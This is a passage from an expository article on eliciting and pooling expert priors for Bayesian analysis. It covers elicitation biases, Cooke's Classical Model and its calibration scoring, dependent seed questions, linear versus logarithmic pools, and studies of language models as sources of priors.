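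The program can reduce the mismatch to nearly zero without finding the expert's prior, as the surgeon's two pairs show. Bockting and Bürkner therefore recommend running the search several times from different starting points and showing the resulting priors to the expert. If some look implausible, the analyst needs to ask more questions. Otherwise, the analyst can choose one or average them. The average includes some uncertainty about what the expert meant, although repeated runs may not find every prior that fits. A prior whose spread shrinks towards zero during the search is also a warning that the answers contain too little information.

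### Biases in the answers

Overconfidence is probably the best-documented bias. Falconer and colleagues cite studies in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% ranges contained the true value. O'Hagan adds that some of these studies may exaggerate the problem, because researchers looking for questions with known answers may prefer those with surprising answers. But people also have trouble distinguishing 95% confidence from near certainty. In one of O'Hagan's courses, participants imagined driving a customer to Heathrow airport and gave an upper limit for the journey time. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether they had to be 95% confident of the limit or "almost sure" of it.

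This vagueness can greatly change a prior's weight. In an example from *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (Evans, Guttman and Li, 2017), an expert is virtually certain that a proportion lies between 25% and 75%. If we read this as 99% certainty and place the peak at 50%, the prior is Beta(12, 12), equivalent to 24 imaginary cases. If the expert would have given the same bounds for a 90% range, the prior should be close to Beta(5, 5), or 10 cases.

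SHELF uses the outer bounds mainly to make experts think about extreme values, and fits the distribution to the median and quartiles. IDEA lets experts choose their own level of confidence, which reduced overconfidence in an earlier experiment that Hemming and colleagues cite. If analysts have enough of an expert's earlier estimates with known outcomes, they can use the past errors to correct the expert's ranges. They can also score the expert on seed questions.

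O'Hagan found clear anchoring in another experiment. About 180 course participants estimated the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 8 million. A random half got the 8 million question first, and on average they gave higher probabilities for both. This happened in all ten courses, except for one question in one course. To counter anchoring in SHELF, experts supply all the numbers in the private round themselves, and they give both bounds before the median so that the two anchors roughly cancel out. This is plausible, but O'Hagan reports no experiment that tests whether they do.

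Experts also give too much weight to cases that come to mind easily, a bias psychologists call availability. A doctor who has just lost an asthmatic patient may overestimate the death rate from asthma. The dossier is meant to correct this by showing experts less memorable evidence as well. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* describes a workshop on Crohn's disease at which some of the 11 experts changed their answers after reviewing the published data. Others did so because they had misread a question or now understood probability distributions better. The briefing therefore affects the answers, but its effect on accuracy is unknown because the workshop had no true values for comparison.

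The answer format can itself cause bias. Some facilitators ask experts to distribute counters over a row of bins, each covering a range of values. This method is easy to understand, but people tend to spread the counters too evenly. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. Those who saw "less than 60" as one bin gave it an average probability of 7.7%, while those who saw the same range split into two bins gave it a total of 10.4%. The sample was small, but the result fits older research. The SHELF guidance recommends quartiles or thirds instead.

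Experts may also have a stake in the result. Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager (2023) faced this problem in *Bayesian Impact Evaluation with Informative Priors* when they collected priors on a Colombian government program that advised firms on management to help them export more. The officials in charge and the participating firms had reasons to praise the program. The researchers asked managers about the average effect on all firms rather than the benefit to their own, and they also questioned academics. They didn't pay for accuracy because the results were too far in the future for a payment to matter. The median official and the median manager expected a bigger increase in the share of firms that export than the median academic did. Their stake in the program could explain this difference, but the groups also knew different things about it.

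The last bias arises when experts already know the data the analyst will use. If the specialist has seen the records of the 20 asthmatics who stayed at home, the stated prior might already be Beta(5, 25). Updating it on the same records gives Beta(7, 43), which counts each of those patients twice. Analysts can avoid this by eliciting the prior before anyone has seen the results, or from people who haven't. Iacovone and colleagues collected priors in 2018, before the program could have had visible effects, and registered them publicly. This necessarily prevents double counting of those results, but it doesn't correct a belief that comes from the same distorted process as the data.

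### Elicited priors and later results

If every countermeasure works, the resulting distribution accurately records what the experts believe. Those beliefs can still be wrong, and only comparing them with later results can reveal this.

*Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* reports that experts who didn't know the trial's results gave opinions similar to the data. In the trial, pharmacists helped general practices to reduce medication errors. However, the researchers had told the experts what size of effect the trial was designed to detect, which may have anchored their opinions.

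In another trial, doctors expected a treatment to help patients at high risk of kidney failure more than those at low risk. The data did not support this expectation, according to *Integrating expert opinions with clinical trial data to analyse low-powered subgroup analyses*. But the subgroups were small, and when the analysis included the experts' beliefs about both the average effect and the difference between the groups, the prior dominated the data.

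The Colombian program gives the most detailed comparison. The government randomly offered places to 100 of 200 firms. Seven officials, eleven academics and ten managers distributed stones over bins to express their beliefs about the effect of an offer, and the researchers pooled the stones within each group. All three groups underestimated participation. Their median forecasts ranged from 58% to 73%, while 83% of the firms offered a place took up the advice.

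The experts overestimated the program's effects. The median academic expected the share of exporting firms to rise by 6 percentage points, and the medians for officials and managers were between 9 and 13 points. The estimated effect was −0.5 points in 2019 (95% interval −9 to 8) and −6.5 points in 2020 (95% interval −15 to 2). Iacovone and colleagues think the forecasts were wrong partly because the program changed. Its emphasis shifted from exports to general management, and some consultants advised firms to concentrate on the domestic market, so the experts had in effect judged a different program from the one the firms received. The pandemic also disrupted trade in 2020. Academics without a stake in the program were too optimistic as well, so agreement between the groups was poor evidence that they were right.

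Where the data were precise, as for the share of exporting firms, they almost completely overrode the elicited priors. For the number of different product-and-country combinations that firms exported in 2019, the priors made the estimate look more precise:

| Source | 95% range of the prior | 95% range after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | – | −1.9 to 1.9 |
| Managers' prior | −1 to 9.6 | −0.8 to 1.8 |
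| Officials' prior | 0.5 to 5 | −0.03 to 2.1 |

Iacovone and colleagues present the narrower ranges as the benefit of using expert knowledge when it agrees with the data. But for this outcome, the range from the data alone was centred on zero, and adding the officials' prior moved it almost entirely above zero. A year later, the estimated effect on this outcome was negative and statistically significant.

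The priors mattered most for the total value of exports. Export value varied so much between firms that the data contained little information about the program's effect on it, so the elicited priors hardly changed. For most outcomes, the analysis gave the program much less than a 10% chance of an effect large enough to justify expanding it. For export value the chance could be much higher, mainly because it still reflected the forecasts of people who had been too optimistic about the outcomes that the data could measure.

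## Scoring experts on questions with known answers, and pooling them

Iacovone and colleagues learned only after the program had run that their experts were too optimistic. An analyst can find this out earlier by testing experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. The best-known method is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. It gives each expert a weight based on their answers to the seed questions, then uses the weights to pool the experts' distributions for the target question, whose answer is unknown. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists nuclear safety, sea level rise and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat among the model's applications.

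### The calibration score

For each seed question, the expert states a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. These three numbers create four bins, and the true value falls in one of them. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest.

The calibration score, which Cooke now calls statistical accuracy, measures how far the actual shares are from these. Let N be the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of true values in bin k and pₖ the expected share. Then

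T = 2N × Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

A perfect match gives a T of zero, and an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The score is the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins.

Suppose two lung specialists, A and B, each answer ten seed questions. Six true values fall outside A's 90% ranges, three on each side, so A's bin counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3:

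T = 20 × (2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)) = 15.0

A calibrated expert would get a T this large about twice in a thousand tries, so A's score is 0.002. B's counts are 1, 4, 5 and 0:

T = 20 × (0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45)) = 1.5

This gives B a score of 0.68. Ten questions are enough to tell A from B, but they don't allow much finer distinctions:

| Bin counts | T | Calibration score |
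|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 1, 4, 5, 0 (B) | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 4, 4, 0 | 3.7 | 0.30 |
| 3, 4, 3, 0 | 7.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (A) | 15.0 | 0.002 |

No expert can score above 0.83, because the expected counts of 0.5 and 4.5 aren't whole numbers and so can't occur. If one more true value had fallen below B's range, B's score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.30. Yet a perfectly calibrated expert has about a 26% chance of two or more misses in ten questions. The chi-square distribution is also a rough approximation with so few questions. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) concede that the score can detect only large differences between experts, but add that such differences usually exist.

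### Information, weights and the cut-off

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless. The Classical Model therefore also computes an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% on each side. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of this interval, then

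information = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ)

The expert's information score is the average over all seed questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the interval and rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated.

Suppose the interval for a question about a percentage runs from 0 to 100. A answers 40, 45 and 50, so the four bins take up 40%, 5%, 5% and 50% of the interval, and the information is 1.76. B answers 20, 45 and 70, so the information is 0.37.

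The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off α:

weight ∝ calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, otherwise 0

If those answers are typical, A's product is 0.0018 × 1.76 ≈ 0.003 and B's is 0.68 × 0.37 ≈ 0.25. A gets about 1% of the weight, even though A's answers contain nearly five times as much information. The calibration score usually dominates because it varies much more than the information score. According to *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), the best and worst calibration scores in a panel generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

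The theory behind the weights requires a positive cut-off but doesn't determine how high it should be. Analysts usually try several cut-offs, score each pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off whose pool scores best. Cooke (2008) credits this idea to the statistician Simon French in *Response to discussants*. Some practitioners set the cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well in practice.

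For the target question, the pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. If A puts the probability of a death rate above 40% at 0.5 and B puts it at 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.2.

### Tests on new questions

Most of the evidence for performance weights comes from the method's developers. In their 2019 paper, Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 516 experts on subjects from volcanoes to child health insurance. Only 133 had calibration scores above 0.05, the usual threshold for a statistical test. The test rejected the other three-quarters as poorly calibrated, though most panels had at least one expert who passed.

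Weights that reward good answers to the seed questions will naturally look good on those same questions. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested them on other questions by leaving out one seed question at a time, computing the weights from the rest and using the pool to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result that coin tosses would match or exceed about one time in five.

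Cooke checked half of these results and confirmed them, but argued that leaving out one question at a time puts performance weights at a disadvantage. For example, specialist A's calibration score on the other nine questions is about 0.008 when the truth on the omitted question fell below A's range, but about 0.0007 when A's range covered it. A therefore has more than ten times as much influence on the questions that A gets wrong. Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of these 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 800 tries.

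Cooke and colleagues ran a larger test on the 49 studies. For each study, they computed weights from 80% of the seed questions and scored the pools on the remaining 20%. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to make this split, and they averaged over all of them. The performance-weighted pool had a higher product of calibration and information in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two pools were equally good, the chance of this would be less than one in five million.

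The advantage of performance weights came entirely from narrower distributions. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be expected to score 0.5. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence may reasonably prefer equal weights.

The test also evaluates the method more than any one set of weights, because the weights can change greatly with the choice of seed questions. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 splits. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the analysts left out.

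Differences in score could come from fatigue, distraction or luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each question and randomly reassigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, repeating the process 1,000 times per study. If experts differ only by luck, the real panel should look like a reshuffled one. If some are consistently better, reshuffling mixes their answers with those of worse colleagues, making the imaginary experts more alike than the real ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the reshuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

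This is strong evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against equal weights, but that doesn't follow. If two experts differ only slightly in skill, ten questions may rank them in the wrong order often enough to make equal weights the safer choice. Cross-validation can test whether the weights are accurate enough to help.

In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tested the method on the Great Barrier Reef forecasts, using 58 participants' final answers to 13 questions. Of these participants, 23 had calibration scores above 0.05. The best participant scored 0.53 rather than the maximum of 0.93 because of a single extra miss. Across the eight groups, performance weights left the pools' median calibration score about the same. With an optimized cut-off, they raised the median information score from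 1.14 to at least 1.56, but the best estimates of some of these pools were less accurate than those of a typical individual. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help but that nobody can guarantee it in advance.

### Honesty, concentration and the choice of questions

Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. A scoring rule is proper if experts maximize their expected score by stating what they believe. The calibration score is not proper in this sense, because it depends only on the bin counts for the whole set. With 20 questions, an expert who knows very little could answer dishonestly by giving one absurdly high range, one absurdly low range and 18 enormous ones, with nine medians far too high and nine far too low. The counts would be 1, 9, 9 and 1, which give a perfect calibration score of 1. The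 enormous ranges would lower only the expert's information score.

The developers reply that the combined score is proper in the long run for a set of questions, and that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality. Nane and Cooke compare two weather forecasters over 1,000 days. Both give probabilities of rain from 5% to 95%, equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it rains on 1% of days, and when the probability is above 50%, it rains on 99%. Under the Brier score, a popular proper rule that averages squared errors, the second forecaster scores 0.18 and the first 0.34 (lower is better).

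Nane and Cooke see this as a defect of the Brier score. But the second forecaster almost always knows whether it will rain and, like the badly calibrated doctor on the ward, only needs relabelled probabilities. The Classical Model doesn't relabel experts' probabilities, so it has good reason to put calibration first, but it can give almost no weight to an expert whose knowledge would be valuable after relabelling.

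The weights often concentrate on one or two people. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes a study of political violence in which one of 15 experts got 98% of the weight. That expert's calibration score was only about 0.001, but everyone else's was even lower. Because the weights always add up to 100%, they don't show whether the whole panel is poorly calibrated. To find out, the analyst has to check the calibration scores of the experts and of the pool.

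Cooke and colleagues have results that favour concentrating the weight on one expert. In their cross-validation, performance-weighted pools scored on average 2.0 times as high as equal-weighted pools when one expert had all the weight, and 1.4 times as high otherwise. But one expert may get all the weight because that expert is unusually good, so the comparison doesn't show that spreading the weight would have been worse.

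Calleo's simulations suggest that omitting the cut-off might have been better. With eight simulated experts, the optimized cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two. On new questions, these pools had between 94% and 101% of the error of equally weighted pools. Without a cut-off, the weights were more even and the error fell to between 81% and 87%. The simulations measured the error of the stated quantiles, while the cross-validation used the Classical Model's own scores, which partly explains why their results support different choices.

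The seed questions must also resemble the target question. Hemming and colleagues advise analysts to use questions that draw on the same knowledge, have the same format and, if possible, concern future events. They also want at least two people who know the field to review the questions. In the ice sheet study, agreeing on good questions took longer than producing them. Even with good seed questions, cross-validation compares them only with each other. The Colombian officials might have been well calibrated about past export figures and still have overrated their own program. Questions of value, such as which of two answers is better, may have no seed questions.

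### When the seed questions share a cause

The chi-square distribution applies only if the seed questions are independent, but analysts often choose related questions because these are the most relevant. In the political violence study, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If attacks rise unexpectedly worldwide, all eight true values may fall in the highest bin. An expert could then get a very low score for failing to predict a single worldwide rise.

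Calleo's paper, published in October 2026, measures this problem. In its simulations, every expert was perfectly calibrated, so a test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of them. The dependence was strongest between questions close together, such as those about neighbouring regions.

| Seed questions | Rejected, independent questions | Rejected, strongly dependent questions | Same, after correction | Equivalent number of independent questions |
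|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 8.9% | 6 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% | 10.8% | 10 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% | 8.9% | 13 |

More questions make the problem worse because the formula counts each one as new evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set can't provide more evidence than about 15 independent questions. The 68% figure is an extreme case, however. The median number of seed questions was ten in the 45 published studies that Calleo examined.

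The correction estimates a design effect δ, the number of dependent questions equivalent to one independent question. In its simplest form, the correction replaces T with T/δ. If δ is 2, specialist A's ten questions count as five, T falls from 15.0 to 7.5 and the calibration score rises from 0.002 to 0.06. Some existing software already does this calculation through a setting called calibration power, but analysts had no statistical basis for choosing its value. Calleo calculated the corrected rates in the table with a more exact version, which simulates calibrated experts on dependent questions.

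Estimating δ is difficult because every question has only one true value. If most of the true values are higher than an expert predicted, the expert may be biased, or the questions may be dependent, so that one surprise affected many of them. The data alone can't fully distinguish these explanations. To avoid excusing biased experts, Calleo estimates the dependence from the order in which the true values fall within an expert's distributions, which a constant bias doesn't change.

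In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 questions were worth about 11 to 13 independent ones, but these numbers rested on assumptions about how far the dependence extends. For the political violence questions, plausible assumptions gave anything from 8 to 15. The correction could lift individual experts above the 5% threshold, but it didn't change the overall verdict on any of the panels. Across the 45 published studies, the share of experts below the threshold falls from 75% to 53% if δ is 2 everywhere.

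The corrected scores are fairer to calibrated experts, but in the simulations, pools weighted by them were about as accurate as the originals or slightly worse, because the original score also penalized very bad experts more heavily. Dependence between the seed questions also matters for cross-validation. If one surprise affects all the seed questions, the experts who happened to be right about it will do well on both parts of a random split. Calleo recommends keeping related questions in the same part, which the developers' test on 49 studies did not do.

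### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The Classical Model uses a linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities. A logarithmic pool multiplies them instead, after raising each to the power of its weight. With weights w that add up to 1,

linear: p(θ) = w₁ × p₁(θ) + w₂ × p₂(θ) + …

logarithmic: p(θ) ∝ p₁(θ)^w₁ × p₂(θ)^w₂ × …

The two formulas treat disagreement very differently. In this table, two experts have equal weights:

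| What the experts believe | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay of 10 ± 1 days and 16 ± 1 days | Two peaks, mean 13, standard deviation 3.2 | One peak, mean 13, standard deviation 1 |
| Probability of 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| Probability of 0% and 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Probability of 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the first row, both experts consider a stay of 12 to 14 days very unlikely. The linear pool gives it a probability of about 2%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 68%. If the experts' errors were independent and their stated uncertainties were right, the six-day gap between their estimates would be more than four standard deviations. It is much more likely that at least one expert is wrong, and the linear pool keeps probability on both estimates.

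The spread of the logarithmic pool doesn't depend on the distance between the two estimates. Neither does the spread under precision weighting, which is the logarithmic pool with both weights set to 1, or Bayes' rule for combining an expert's prior with independent data. Multiplying probabilities also lets one expert who rules something out overrule everyone else, as the third row shows.

The last row shows a weakness of both pools. Suppose an event has a 50% base rate, and two doctors with independent evidence each give it 80%. Each doctor's evidence alone gives odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds should be 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, but neither pool can exceed 80%. A pool of calibrated experts can therefore be miscalibrated. Tang and Zhang (2026) try to solve this problem in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* by using information about how the experts' forecasts relate to each other.

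Many analysts average the experts' quantiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the result is 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert believes in. Averaging medians can also go wrong when some answers are extreme. In an American study of foodborne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the linear pools were close to the correct answer of 200.

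Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians typically produced 1.46 times the error of an equal-weighted linear pool and 1.65 times the error of a performance-weighted pool whose weights could change from question to question. These ratios imply that the equal-weighted pool's error was typically about 1.13 times that of the performance-weighted pool, so most of the improvement came from pooling whole distributions and only a small part from scoring the experts.

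### When experts share their errors

Averaging works because different people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of K experts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

variance of the average = (Kσ² + K(K − 1)rσ²) / K² = σ² × (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

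With independent errors, 20 experts reduce the variance to 1/20 of a single expert's. Shared errors quickly remove this advantage:

| Correlation r | Share of the variance left with 20 experts | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the average's typical error is only about 2% smaller than one expert's. Even with an infinite panel, the average would keep a fraction r of one expert's error variance, where r is the correlation. The algebra is the same as for dependent seed questions, with experts in place of questions.

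The ice sheet study suggests how large r can be. For each expert and question, Nane and Cooke recorded the percentile at which the true value fell in the expert's distribution. If errors had been independent, the average percentile for each question should have been close to 50. It ranged from 11 to 94, so on some questions nearly the whole panel was wrong in the same direction. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these percentiles, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. If that 55% corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.5, the 20 experts provided about as much information as two independent ones. This is a rough conversion from a single study, and earlier research that Cooke and colleagues cite found large error correlations for very few experts. *Probability Forecasts and Their Combination* lists dependence among forecasters as an unsolved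 problem in the field.

Workshops such as SHELF and the feedback between Delphi rounds may increase the correlation between experts' errors, because experts who see the same evidence and each other's answers tend to move closer together. These methods can still be worthwhile if they reduce individual errors enough.

Performance weights can't remove an error that every expert makes. If 20 lung specialists underestimate the danger to asthmatics because they all work in hospitals with intensive care, a 21st from such a hospital would add almost no information. One from a hospital without intensive care might reveal the error, but an equally weighted pool would give that opinion a weight of only 1/21.

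## Language models as a source of expert priors

An analyst who can't find a specialist can ask a language model instead. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a large share of the world's written text, including medical papers. The analyst describes the problem, names the variables and asks for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. These two numbers define a normal distribution, which serves as the coefficient's prior in Bayes' rule.

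Language models are most attractive as a source of priors where patients and experts are both scarce. In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare standard radiotherapy with a schedule of fewer, larger doses, but had data on only 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They told three chatbots to act as a radiation oncologist, review the published trials and propose a prior for the hazard ratio, which is above 1 if patients on the larger doses die at a higher rate. This took minutes, whereas they would have expected to spend weeks getting priors from human experts.

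| Chatbot | Prior median | 95% range of the prior | Reported posterior median | Posterior median by the precision formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 | 0.85 to 2.77 | 2.74 | about 1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.10 | 0.77 to 1.57 | 2.68 | about 1.2 |
| Grok | 1.07 | 0.89 to 1.28 | 2.71 | about 1.1 |

The chatbots' priors give the same direction for the effect but differ in how certain they are. Grok's prior is so narrow that it has about ten times the weight of ChatGPT's. Evans and colleagues find it reassuring that all three priors led to nearly the same result, but these priors can't have produced it. With an almost flat prior, the data gave a ratio of 2.76 and a 95% range from 1 to 10. An estimate that vague should have moved most of the way towards Grok's prior, as the last column shows. The priors probably never entered the calculation as intended, so the study is evidence that the method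 is fast but not that it helps.

A language model's prior can also repeat an error in the data. If hospital records make asthma look protective, papers based on such records will report the same pattern, and a model trained on them may return it as a prior. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, warn that no check that compares a prior with the data at hand can detect this shared error.

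### An audit with hidden names and new data

Zou and Liu published the most thorough test of such priors in November 2026. They prompted language models to act as an expert statistician and give a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each coefficient. All variables are standardized, so a coefficient of 0.3 means the outcome rises by 0.3 standard deviations when the feature rises by one. They prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 three times for each of five datasets. They used Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for those five datasets and for all the remaining tests.

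For the main comparison, they fitted regressions to small samples, predicted the remaining cases and repeated this for 100 random splits. The competitor was the best of several priors centred on zero, most of which adjust their spread to the data. This is a harder standard than the nearly flat prior that many studies use. With 20 training cases, the model's prior changed the typical prediction error as follows:

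| Dataset | Change in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | −5.8% | −8.0% to −3.5% |
| California house prices, partly simulated | −3.2% | −5.0% to −1.5% |
| Diabetes | −0.8% | −1.8% to +0.3% |
| California house prices, real | +25% | +5.5% to +48% |

Only the first is a clear gain, and it shrank to 2.2% with 50 cases and disappeared with 100. On the partly simulated data, the advantage disappeared by 35 cases. The large loss in the last row comes from a few extreme houses. For houses within the range of the training data, Claude's prior predicted better than the others.

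To find out where the gains came from, Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the description. Claude then returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient, and Gemini's means were at or near zero. The useful information therefore came from the names, but this doesn't show whether the models understood them or relied on memory. Gemini could not have memorized the 1,434 sales in the New York data, because they took place between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after its training had ended, but it could have remembered how floor area usually relates to price.

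Three physics and economics problems tested reasoning more directly. The prompt described the setting, such as the pressure drop in a pipe, without giving the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave irrelevant variables a mean of exactly zero, but its estimates of the size of the effects were often far off.

### Twenty answers with one error

Asking again did not help, because the errors in the means had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, models from different companies and rewordings of the prompt. With Gemini, the average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer, as expected from the formula for shared errors. Precision weighting counts the 20 answers as independent evidence. When Zou and Liu combined them this way for the diabetes data, the share of coefficients inside the 90% intervals fell from 76% to 10%.

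Much of the shared error has an identifiable cause. A regression coefficient describes the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, but the models tended to report how each feature relates to the outcome on its own. Suppose floor area has a coefficient of 0.5 for house prices, the number of bathrooms has no effect of its own, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Taken alone, bathrooms then have a slope of

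0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

A model that returns 0.4 for bathrooms brings a confounded association back into an analysis designed to remove it. In the partly simulated California data, this kind of mistake made up about 97% of the squared error in Gemini's means. Giving Gemini the correlations and explicitly asking for effects with the other features held fixed hardly changed its answers for the real California data. But this kind of mistake can't be the only cause, because the errors were just as correlated on a test with randomly drawn coefficients.

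Zou and Liu then chose 18 further problems using selection rules they had fixed in advance. With 20 training cases, Gemini's priors reduced the error on six of them, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and increased it on four, by 8.8% to 57%. On the other eight, the change ranged from a 1.2% reduction to a 3.7% increase. Two of the four failures, including the worst, involved simulated data whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated. The other two involved real air quality measurements and voting data. Even without the simulated cases, the largest increase in error was 17.5%, more than twice the largest reduction.

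The models' stated spreads were erratic. Depending on the dataset and model, the 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients. Claude's intervals contained all ten for diabetes but only four of ten for breast cancer. On the three datasets where the prior helped, using the model's own spread gave slightly better predictions than fitting the spread to the data. On the test with random coefficients, which no model could have predicted, using the model's own spread did about four times as much harm as fitting it, measured against a standard normal prior.

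### How often the stated intervals contain the truth

Measuring overconfidence well takes more questions than the handful of coefficients in a regression. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about personality, health and jobs, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They could compute every answer from survey or labour market data. Depending on the model and its settings, only 9% to 44% of the models' 95% intervals contained the true value. In the studies of human experts that Falconer and colleagues cite, at least 65% of intervals did, though the questions were different.

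Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a typical error of about 23% of the true value, and 43% of its intervals contained the truth. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a typical error of about 90%, and about 10% of its intervals contained the truth. More reasoning before the answer had no consistent effect. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium effort. Across all reasoning models, however, extra effort widened the intervals, but they did not contain the truth significantly more often. Some models also seemed more accurate at low effort because they answered fewer of the hard questions.

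Hobor and colleagues repaired the intervals with conformal prediction, which needs questions with known answers, much like the Classical Model. On 30% of the questions, they divided each error by the width of the stated interval. They then chose q so that about 95% of these ratios were no larger than q. For the remaining questions,

corrected interval = estimate ± q × stated width

This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, with q typically between 2 and 5. The paper describes this as widening the intervals two to five times, but the formula extends them q widths on each side of the estimate, so the corrected intervals are four to ten times as wide. If a model estimates 18% with a range of 15% to 21% and q is 3, the corrected range is 0% to 36%. The correction does not change the estimate itself. On percentage questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was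 18% and the median true value was 40%, which is still outside the corrected range in this example.

A poorly calibrated prior can still be better than almost no prior. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested an older generation of models on 178 statistics and found their priors about as informative as five real observations. When they combined each prior from OpenAI's o4-mini with five observations, the result was closer to the truth in about 70% of cases than an estimate that started from a nearly flat prior. Five observations' worth of information is useful in a tiny study, but a narrow stated spread can give the prior the weight of hundreds of observations.

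### Reading a prior from word probabilities

Another approach avoids asking the model for numbers. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, start a sentence such as "The impact of age on income is" and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Each phrasing gives a score:

score = ln(probability of "positive" / probability of "negative")

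If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The average score over ten phrasings becomes the prior mean, and the standard deviation becomes the prior's spread.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets. To make the data misleading, they removed certain groups from each training sample, then measured predictions for the whole population. On income data, a regression trained on the distorted sample ranked only 41% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing. The prior raised this to 75%, compared with 81% for a regression trained on a representative sample. They report that the prior recovered an average of 42% of the accuracy lost to the distortion, but this average counts cases where the prior reduced accuracy as zero. With those losses included, the average is about 34%.

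The method failed on three datasets. For bank marketing, the prior lowered the share of correctly ranked pairs from 78% to 65%. For a power plant, a standard normal prior cut the squared error from 515 to 24, but the language model's prior left it at 510. The language model got the direction of the effects right but not their size. The score is prone to this error because a model can assign high confidence to an effect being positive even if the effect is tiny. The spread has a similar flaw because it measures how consistently the model answers, and Zou and Liu found that answers to reworded prompts share nearly all their error.

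The results are still encouraging for samples that leave out part of the population, since the literature may describe the missing relationships well. They are less informative about confounding, because the literature may contain the same false pattern as the data.

### Performance weights for a panel of models

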